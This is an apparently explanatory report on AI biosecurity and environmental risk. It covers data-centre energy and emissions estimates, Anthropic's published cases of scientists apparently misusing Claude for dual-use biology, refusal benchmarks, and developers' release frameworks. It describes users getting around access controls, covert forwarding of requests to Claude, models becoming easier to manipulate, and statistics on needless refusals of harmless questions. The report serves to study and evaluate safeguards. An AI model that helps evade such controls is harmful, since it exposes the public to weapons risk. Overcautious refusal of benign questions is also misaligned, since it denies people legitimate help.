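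Beginners may be in more danger, judging by the Canadian records. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024, of whom 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection. Those 36 had a median of 4.5 years of laboratory experience, compared with eight years for the others. Infections were confirmed or suspected in eight of the 113 exposed students (7.1%) and 21 of the 788 exposed technicians (2.7%).

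This is weaker evidence than it seems that beginners are more likely to have accidents. Tran and colleagues judged the difference in median experience to have little practical significance. Students also mostly work in universities, where the pathogens and tasks differ from those in hospitals. The data cover only people who had been exposed, and calculating whether students or technicians have a higher accident rate would also require knowing how many in each group worked safely.

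### Waste and heat in automated chemistry

Chemistry produces waste even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chemist runs 20 reactions a week with 100 millilitres of solvent in each, while a robot runs 500 with 10 millilitres in each. The robot uses a tenth as much solvent per reaction, but 5 litres a week compared with the chemist's 2. If the robot's software is rewarded only for high yields, the reward does not favour cleaner solvents or stopping early. Designers can include waste reduction in the goal, but they have to decide how much yield to give up for it.

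EBRC suggested that AI could do routine checks in partly automated laboratories while people supervise. This could reduce waste and the chance that a system produces a harmful compound by mistake. The benefit depends on whether supervisors have time to understand what they approve, and finding that time gets harder as the number of experiments grows.

Another problem is that a reaction that gives off heat may stay cool in a laboratory flask but can overheat when a company scales it up to a tank. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface area. The reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, while much of the cooling happens at the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling area. Industrial ingredients may also contain impurities that were absent from the laboratory versions.

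Chemical engineers use heat measurements and pilot batches to catch these well-known problems, but AI could propose more reactions than a company's safety staff can check. There appears to be no public register of accidents in self-driving chemistry laboratories, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

### When the release is alive

The risk quotient works poorly for engineered organisms. A spilled chemical usually becomes more dilute, but a microbe may multiply, spread and pass genes to other microbes.

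Regulators assess planned releases of organisms case by case. European Union rules require applicants to explain which characteristics of an organism could cause harm, how serious the harm would be, how likely it is at the release site, and how they would manage the risk. Developers normally move from contained work to small trials and then to wider use, with results at each stage informing the next.

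In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews some engineered microbes under federal chemicals law. Developers must normally apply at least 60 days before a field trial and give notice 90 days before starting commercial production. Other agencies review other products, depending on their use.

These reviews concern the organism and its intended use, so they apply whether or not AI helped design it. AI could still make them harder by producing designs with no close natural relatives, because assessors learn much about an organism from its relatives.

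The release rules also don't prevent organisms from escaping by accident, which laboratory containment is meant to do. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* found few reports of infections or accidents involving genetically modified organisms. That is mildly reassuring, but the review dates from 2018, before most current AI tools existed, and there may be few reports partly because laboratories rarely publish their accidents.

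### From chips shipped to electricity used

Data centres affect the environment every day, even without an accident. The most detailed estimates of their electricity use in the US come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts consumption in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), which was 4.7% of the country's electricity.

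No one adds up the meters of every data centre, so LBNL works from equipment. It starts with market analysts' figures for the servers and chips shipped each year, then uses their expected lifetimes to estimate how many are still running. For AI servers with specialised chips, the main assumption is five years. LBNL then estimates each type of server's average power:

average power = (working power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

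Utilisation is a server's average workload over the year, as a share of its maximum. LBNL expects servers that answer users' requests to have a utilisation of about 20% in 2030, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. At that utilisation, a hypothetical server with a maximum rating of 10 kilowatts that draws 7 when working and 2 when idle would average (7 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) = 3 kilowatts, more than half of it from idling. The same server would average 6 kilowatts if it trained models at 80% utilisation.

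LBNL estimates annual electricity use by multiplying the average power per server by the number of servers and the hours in a year, then adding the electricity used by storage and networking equipment. It multiplies this total by a factor that accounts for cooling and power losses. The factor averaged 1.45 across US data centres in 2024.

The table gives LBNL's projections for 2030. Each middle row changes one assumption in the reference case, and the last two rows combine the assumptions that lower or raise consumption.

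| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation when answering requests | 782 | 14.2% |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5% |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3% |

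Idle power and utilisation affect the estimate most, and the evidence on both is limited. Idle power was 20% of the maximum in measurements at another national laboratory, but some industry experts told LBNL that it could reach 50% in commercial data centres that keep servers ready to respond quickly. LBNL's highest assumption is 30%. The range of 521 to 843 TWh therefore shows how the estimate varies under LBNL's chosen assumptions, and the true figure could fall outside it.

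These totals also include ordinary computing, such as email and online shopping. In the reference case, AI servers directly use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres worldwide consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Consumption grew 17% that year, and 50% at centres focused on AI. The IEA projects that data centres will consume about 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.5% to about 3%.

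The two projections are hard to reconcile. LBNL's reference case for the United States would be more than two-thirds of the IEA's world total in 2030, although the US share was less than half in 2024. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States was only about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections make the fastest near-term growth less likely, while LBNL does not model changes in grid power availability. If the shortages last, the IEA's figure may be more realistic.

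Efficiency gains do not guarantee that AI's total energy use will fall. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by a factor of at least ten each year. But video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer, and more people are using AI.

### Water, carbon and a disagreement about the grid

LBNL's latest national figures for water and emissions are for 2023, because its 2026 update covers only electricity. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres more, through evaporation at power stations and reservoirs, and caused greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

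To get the indirect figures, LBNL assigned each data centre to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches electricity supply and demand in a region. It then used the region's mix of power stations to estimate water use and emissions per kilowatt-hour. The national average for data centres was 4.52 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which multiplied by 176 billion kilowatt-hours gives nearly 800 billion litres.

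A national average can be misleading for a particular town. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, reported that direct water use ranges from 0.1 to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the climate, the cooling system and the size of the building. At the average of 0.36 litres, a 150-megawatt data centre would need about 450 million litres a year, which could seriously strain the supply in a dry county but matter little beside a large river. Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* points out that LBNL's estimate predates much of the AI boom and leaves out water used by on-site power plants.

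Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, examined 403 of the largest US data centres from May 2024 to April 2025, using satellite images to check their data. They estimated that these centres used 68–99 TWh and caused 37–54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, 48% above the national average of 370. LBNL's earlier estimate was 340 grams, slightly below average.

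Both teams used regional grid data, and the higher figure doesn't seem to fit the fuel mix that Guidi and colleagues report, in which coal supplies 15.2% of the electricity and gas 38.2%. US power stations typically emit about 1,050 grams per kilowatt-hour from coal and 440 from gas, so this mix would emit about 330 grams per kilowatt-hour (0.152 × 1,050 + 0.382 × 440), which is close to LBNL's estimate. Unless the plants supplying these data centres are unusually dirty, the central estimate of 45 million tonnes may be about 18 million too high.

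Both methods are also limited because they assign each data centre the region's average electricity mix. A new data centre may cause a particular gas plant to run for longer, so its added emissions could be well above the average. Company contracts to pay for new wind or solar power could have the opposite effect, but LBNL left them out because it lacked data on individual facilities.

Worldwide, the IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

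### Gas turbines in Memphis

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but other pollutants do most of their harm near the source. Local pollution has become more important as developers burn gas on site to avoid long waits for grid connections. The IEA expects data centres to have 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. To provide a reliable supply, developers would have to build 30–70% more capacity than is needed to meet demand.

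The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with gas turbines that had no air permits. Local officials initially treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 in aerial photographs in March 2025. Thermal images the following month suggested that 33 were running.

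In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The permit capped their emissions of several pollutants, including 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. The data centre had opened about a year earlier, so residents had no site-specific limit to enforce during that time.

The city also commissioned air tests at three places on two days in June 2025, and announced that they found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. The law centre objected that the tests left out ozone and were too short. Two days of testing can't establish what people breathe over a year, though it can detect a severe problem on those days. Memphis also has an oil refinery and other industry nearby, so investigators would need longer monitoring, wind records and emissions data to work out how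 much pollution came from the turbines.

### Continuing pollution and projected accidents

Data centres certainly pollute, although the national totals are estimated rather than metered. There is dispute over how much they pollute and how much of that pollution to attribute to AI. LBNL's highest projection for 2030 is 1.6 times its lowest, while expert estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak vary far more widely.

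For accidental releases, it is not yet clear that AI has had any effect, or whether it will lead to more accidents or fewer.

Preventing accidental releases may deserve more money than reducing pollution from data centres, even though the pollution is better documented. Pollution builds up fairly predictably, and regulators can limit it with permits, cleaner power and better cooling. Most laboratory accidents harm few people or none, but a single escape of a pathogen that spreads easily could do more damage than many years of exhaust from data-centre turbines. Such escapes are so rare that records of ordinary spills are little help in estimating how likely they are.

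Better records could still show whether AI is changing the accident rate. GovAI's proposed registry would cover AI-enabled work and near misses, which are more common than infections and so provide more data. Calculating a rate would also require counts of the experiments people completed safely with and without AI.

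## What is observed after models are released

Once a model is on sale, its developer can see at least some of what customers ask it. This is evidence of how people use the model for their own aims, which exams and laboratory trials cannot provide because the assessor decides what to ask. Developers hold nearly all of this evidence, and outsiders learn only what developers publish.

### What developers can and can't see

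A company that runs a model on its own servers has details of each account, such as an email address and an approximate location, and usually has the conversations, at least for a time. Classifiers check requests and answers automatically, and staff can later read an account's conversations together, which helps because a single request often looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a customer buying goods for Russian military and government buyers. Each request for a quote or a supplier's name seemed mundane by itself.

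Conversations can also reveal events in the physical world. Within hours of testing a guided rocket, one group came back to Claude to work out why the test had failed, which is how Anthropic learned of the apparent failure.

Most of a classifier's alarms are likely to be false, even if the classifier is very good. Suppose a million people ask biology questions in a month and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, would flag about 1,009 people, of whom fewer than 1% would mean harm. Investigators therefore have to look at each case, and the number of flagged accounts is likely to overstate the number of would-be attackers.

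Investigators can review past conversations only if the company has kept them, and some services promise customers not to keep any. One account can also have many users. An account in Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Anthropic could therefore see conversations with these customers, who thought they were using Kimi.

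Developers see little of what happens outside their own service. They don't know whether an experiment took place unless a user mentions it, and they can't see what a user asks another company's model. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, which did not involve biology, the user was running a second model on an internal network.

The developer of a downloadable model may be able to count downloads, but it can't see the conversations people have with the model on their own computers. It also can't ban anyone or add a filter to copies that people already have. A company that hosts such a model for paying customers can monitor them, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy instead. The same is true of the many biological design tools that scientists release openly.

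Published cases of misuse come from closed models whose developers look for misuse and choose to report it. The lack of similar reports about Kimi K3 or Beam is not evidence that people use those models more responsibly.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases of possible misuse of its service for biological weapons, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. To its knowledge, it was the first company to publish evidence of such possible misuse of its own service. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic did not name their institutions or countries.

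Anthropic treated all five cases as dual-use research and did not class any of them as an attempt to build a weapon. It looked at who was doing the work as well as what the work was. In the first case, for example, a grant application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution, although its classifier had already blocked the requests.

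Two of the five cases fell within the areas that Anthropic's biological classifiers are meant to restrict, and Anthropic believes the classifiers worked well there. The other three were largely outside those areas. Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these three cases involved trained scientists doing research that could lead to medicines.

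All the misuse in the threat report involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which another developer secretly used a model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic found no biological misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. This doesn't show that scientists of this kind had no interest in them, because Fable has stronger biological safeguards and Mythos is not open to the general public.

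Anthropic described how much help Claude gave in some of the cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which can do expert-level biology research, according to Anthropic. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical", covering data analysis and study planning. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The scientists could presumably have written one themselves, but more slowly. Neither case measures uplift, because there was no comparison group.

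Anthropic banned the accounts and used its findings to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users were in unsupported regions. It could enforce that regional restriction without deciding whether the research was harmful.

The word "disrupted" can suggest more than Anthropic achieved. Elsewhere in the threat report, Anthropic defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the people involved. The operator in the first case returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same line of research. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published its findings. A ban also does not affect a laboratory's freezers, staff or funding.

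### Why Anthropic could not settle intent

Anthropic said it was not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm. The same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and a conversation shows only the purpose that the user gives. Someone who openly asks for help with an attack is easy to classify but probably not very capable. A capable attacker would have a respectable explanation, just as an honest scientist would.

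The scientists might not know what their work was for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If the same were true today, even a complete and truthful record of a scientist's conversations could not show what the programme was for.

Anthropic concludes that the cases show no imminent threat but do show state-linked dual-use research by people who routinely got around its access controls. This conclusion is fairly modest, and the published facts support most of it. Readers can't check the links to particular states, because Anthropic withheld the names they would need.

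### Five cases do not give a rate

It is tempting to turn the cases into a rate, such as five in nine months. The number of published cases depends on two things besides the number of attempts:

published cases = attempts × P(detected) × P(published if detected)

If Anthropic detected half of all attempts and published half of those, five published cases would mean 20 attempts. If it detected one in twenty and published one in ten of those, the same five cases would mean 1,000. No public information narrows this range much. The number of attempts to cause harm could be lower than five, or even zero, since some or all of these scientists may have been doing legitimate research.

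Anthropic did not choose the cases to be representative. It described those in the threat report as the most notable and novel it had found. In biology, it deliberately reported subtle cases, in which the work looked plausible and only the context raised concern. The absence of beginners from the five cases is therefore not evidence that beginners don't try. Their requests may be cruder, and the classifiers may block them before there is much to investigate.

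The company also has incentives both to publish cases and to withhold them. Detailed cases make its monitoring look effective and support its argument that developers should keep conversation data and give advanced biological help only to verified users. But they also publicize the misuse of its product. It is therefore hard to say whether a neutral body would have published more or fewer than five cases.

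In one more systematic search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not reveal how many had such potential.

Even with that number, the search would not give a rate for Claude's users in general, because Anthropic looked only at activity it had already linked to certain institutions. Finding 35 efforts in one month also does not imply 420 in a year, since a research project can last for years and the same efforts could turn up in every monthly search.

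Trends will be hard to interpret for similar reasons. If Anthropic's next report has ten biology cases, misuse may have doubled, Claude may have more users, or the investigators may have become better at detecting misuse. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the company examined, how it examined them, and how many it cleared.

### Alarmed and cautious readings

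Some of the coverage went beyond the evidence. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) made a claim in its headline that Anthropic had not made. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) was more careful, because "possible" leaves the purpose open.

The stronger reason for alarm is the lack of oversight. Bettelheim and Owens reported the cases alongside growing calls for the US government to review new models and news that a Stanford team had used AI to design a synthetic virus. Gounder reported that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. But he called it "more serious bad news" that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks at a national security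 level. Because no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish anything, as Gounder noted, a less careful company could have had the same customers without telling anyone.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in these cases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious by itself. A military institute's involvement does not prove that a programme is offensive either, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

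Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publication records, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and separate evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Most of that evidence would not appear in a chat log. He accepts that concealment can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also be a sign of ambitious scientists who want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European counterparts get.

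The cautious reading of the scientists' intent is stronger and is consistent with Anthropic's statements. But Koblentz's points don't address Inglesby's complaint, which would be just as serious if all five scientists were innocent. The cases show that trained scientists at state-linked institutions want to use these models enough to break the rules. This is relevant to the dispute over whether threat models should start with beginners or experts, but it doesn't settle it, because Anthropic had looked for experts.

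### Testing refusals again and again

Outsiders can't read customers' conversations, but they can send a model their own requests and record which ones it refuses. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark does this with 542 prompts written by experts with doctoral-level knowledge. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three risk tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Desired response to a general user |
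|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Potentially risky topics that verified researchers should have access to | Refuse |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including some close to the boundary | Answer |

The first two tiers produce a "refuse" score, the share of hazardous prompts that the model refuses. The third produces a "permit" score, the share of benign prompts that it answers. Each score is easy to maximise alone. A model could get a perfect refuse score by refusing every question about biology, but it would then be useless to a medical student. Answering every prompt, including the hazardous ones, would give it a perfect permit score.

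Developers usually publish how well safeguards worked around the time of release, but they keep adjusting the safeguards afterwards. SecureBio noticed this when it retested one leading model from each of four developers while writing its first paper on BioTIER. The refuse score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46% to 74%. In the first test, the model itself declined the requests, but in the second, a separate filter blocked nearly all of those that failed. Google seems to have added or tightened a filter without changing the model.

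In October 2026 SecureBio began running BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores stayed about the same. The largest change was in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% a week later, while its refuse score remained near 99%. SecureBio notes that this fits Anthropic's 9 November statement that it had been reducing its classifiers' false alarms.

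xAI's Grok 4.7 showed a smaller change in the opposite direction. Its refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%, so the share of hazardous prompts that got past its safeguards nearly doubled, from 11.5% to about 20%. Its permit score was already between 97% and 99%. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to filters outside the models themselves.

Averaging the two scores would be a mistake. Grok 4.7 would end the month with an average of about 89% and Opus 5.5 with about 78%, although Grok let through about one in five hazardous prompts and Opus about one in a hundred. Whether Opus 5.5's added protection is worth its refusal of more than four in ten benign questions depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which no benchmark can determine.

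The refuse score also combines two tiers of very different severity, so it doesn't show which tier a fall of eight or nine points came from. Such a fall would be alarming if it came from the highest-risk topics, but much less so if it came from subjects that verified researchers are supposed to discuss.

BioTIER measures how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts. It doesn't measure how many customers ask such questions, or whether a persistent user would eventually get an answer. For an open-weight model, the scores apply only to the copy SecureBio tested. Repeated testing is still valuable because the Opus and Grok results show that a score can become outdated within weeks, so an assessment of a model's safeguards should give the date of the test.

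### MI5's assessment in October 2026

Intelligence agencies can investigate what people do away from a chatbot, including people who use downloadable models. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that in his October speech, MI5's Ken McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. According to EconoTimes, he said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

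McCallum said MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to Reuters. He did not publicly report any of them using it to make biological weapons.

MI5 would probably know if a biological attack had taken place in Britain, so its statement is good evidence that none has. It is weaker evidence that nobody is preparing one, because MI5 could miss a small group working quietly.

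The absence of an attack also does little to narrow estimates of the risk, because it is almost equally likely under high and low estimates. Chatbots have been widely available for about four years. If the chance of an individual or small group starting an epidemic were 1% a year, Righetti's higher estimate, there would be about a 96% chance of four years without one. At the lower estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance would be over 99%.

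## How assessments change release, access and security decisions

A company has to decide whether to release a model before it can see how the public uses it. Its evidence at that point is mostly the model's exam scores and tests of its safeguards, sometimes with a planning exercise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add protection. Setting these thresholds in advance makes it harder for staff to explain away an unwelcome result close to a launch.

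### Known weapons and new ones

Two of the three companies separate help with weapons that already exist from help with inventing new ones.

| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | The model could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
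| OpenAI | "High": a beginner working with a known pathogen | "Critical": an expert working on a novel pathogen |
| Google DeepMind | One level covers both: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Same level |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is the most specific about new weapons. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The relevant specialists number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date avoids a problem with marginal risk, in which each model looks harmless compared with the one before it.

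Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also measures uplift against a world without generative AI. But once a model has crossed the threshold, the company may consider rivals' models when deciding on release. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Reflection made a similar argument when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. The reasoning is sound for any one release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

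In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for models that could contribute to "significant but not severe harm". A model that could help with a small poisoning might reach this level while remaining far below the main one.

All these definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticises the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's estimates, that could be anywhere from 2,000 people to all 20 million.

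### Who turns a score into a decision

At OpenAI, staff compare the test results with the thresholds and write an internal report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then makes a recommendation, and senior management decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

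Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main one, so that a model gets a closer review before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the main threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve that case before release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI's process has the same weakness, because the people who approve a release work for the company that will profit from it.

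Anthropic now commits to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the careless ones will determine how fast the technology advances.

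The two lists differ most on models that could help create new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

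When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security and filters on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the decision precautionary. The company had not shown that Opus 4 could help a beginner with basic scientific training build a weapon, but it could "no longer confidently rule out" that possibility. The model had done well on exams, and people who used it had written much better plans than people with only the internet.

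The limited laboratory evidence pointed the other way. In 2024 Anthropic had run a trial in which participants carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with an earlier Claude model and the others with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but only eight people took part, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts thought. That reading made the lack of uplift less reassuring, because it suggested that beginners could do more than expected even without a model's help.

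A simple calculation shows why a company might act before it has proof. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm if it is and the company does nothing, and *C* the cost of the protections. If the protections would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

p × H > C

If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of the protections, the company should act when there is more than a 0.1% chance that the model is over the threshold. The evidence from an evaluation would have to be extraordinarily strong to bring the probability below that. This reasoning would justify almost any measure if the imagined harm were large enough, so it works best for protections that are cheap and easy to reverse. A filter that blocks a narrow set of topics is fairly cheap, while abandoning the model would have cost far more and needed a stronger case.

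The Active Site trial, which began the following month, found no significant benefit for beginners. It couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, though, so it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Anthropic was at first unsure about one model, but by 2026 it was treating several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons.

OpenAI changed its reasoning in the same way at about the same time. Its *GPT-5 System Card* rates the model High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model met the definition of that rating.

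### Ratings in the latest system cards

OpenAI went on to give the High rating to all three versions of GPT-5.6, then to GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models. The rating therefore does little to distinguish its recent models, and the judgement that none has reached Critical in biology is more informative. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't".

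OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company is preparing for that rating. It is developing four scenarios of expert misuse and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it choose five bottlenecks to watch: coming up with ideas, designing something new, laboratory help, operational help, and automated laboratories. These match the gaps in existing tests fairly well, since most published tests cover only troubleshooting.

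OpenAI's response to a Critical rating in cybersecurity suggests what one in biology might involve. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools, and let only a restricted group use it at first. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. The rating also changed what customers received.

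The card also shows a drawback of stronger refusals. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its separate filters, the share of unsafe responses to the most severe biology requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but needless refusals of harmless questions doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That looks like a good trade-off, although the increase in needless refusals probably affects many more people because harmless questions are so much more common.

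A company's own tests can make a model look safer than an outsider's tests do. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 94% for safe responses to severe requests, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio's prompts include subjects that it thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss, and OpenAI counts an answer as safe if it leaves out the dangerous part. Still, the model looks safer from OpenAI's score alone than from both results together. OpenAI released the model, and no rule required it to meet SecureBio's standard.

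### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of an outside test that changed a model before release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gave SecureBio access | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivered preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied revised versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report | 18 |
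| 17 November | OpenAI released the model | 22 |
| 2 December | SecureBio published its findings | 37 |

OpenAI protects its models with trained refusals and separate filters. SecureBio tested versions with different combinations of the two. With the filters switched off, one early version almost never refused a set of hazardous requests that previous OpenAI models had always refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all the requests.

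SecureBio found that a backup was missing, but the product would not have answered its customers' dangerous requests, because versions with the full set of safeguards had refused them throughout. Suppose that trained refusals stop 95% of dangerous requests and the filters independently stop 95% of the rest. One request in 400 then gets through, compared with one in 20 without the refusals. Real layers often fail on the same requests, so the true benefit of a second layer is smaller. OpenAI trains its refusals and filters separately to reduce this overlap. The refusals matter most when a company turns its filters off for approved users, because the model's own training is then the only safeguard against a harmful answer.

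OpenAI also disclosed in its system card that it had adjusted how the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become easier to manipulate. It is unclear whether this problem was related to the missing refusals. SecureBio, an outside team, found those within four days, though OpenAI might have found them on its own.

Eighteen days is enough time for automated exams, repeated refusal tests and some probing by SecureBio's own virologists. It is also enough to retest a repair, though SecureBio had only a week for that. The schedule was less tight for the exams than it looks. Every version used the same underlying model and differed only in its safeguards, so an exam score from October was still informative in November.

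The window is much too short for a laboratory trial, and even a two-day planning exercise needs participants, graders and time to mark the plans. Fast tests are good at catching faults like the missing refusals, which show up as soon as somebody sends the right requests, but poor at catching dangers that emerge only when a determined person works with the model for a month. A longer window would help, as would the separate timetable METR has proposed for slow trials.

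SecureBio published its findings 15 days after OpenAI released the model. Outside scientists could still criticise the assessment, but it was too late for them or the rest of the public to influence the decision to launch.

### Filters, verified users and guarded weights

Test results influence how strict a company makes its filters. Anthropic's classifiers block only a narrow range of content. OpenAI adds monitoring across conversations. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes automated systems and human experts who watch for violations and can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious setting for high-risk situations.

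OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer getting past its safeguards than about sustained help. It reasons that an attacker would need tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can gradually discourage the attacker. This argument is more convincing for beginners than for trained scientists, who may need only one good answer.

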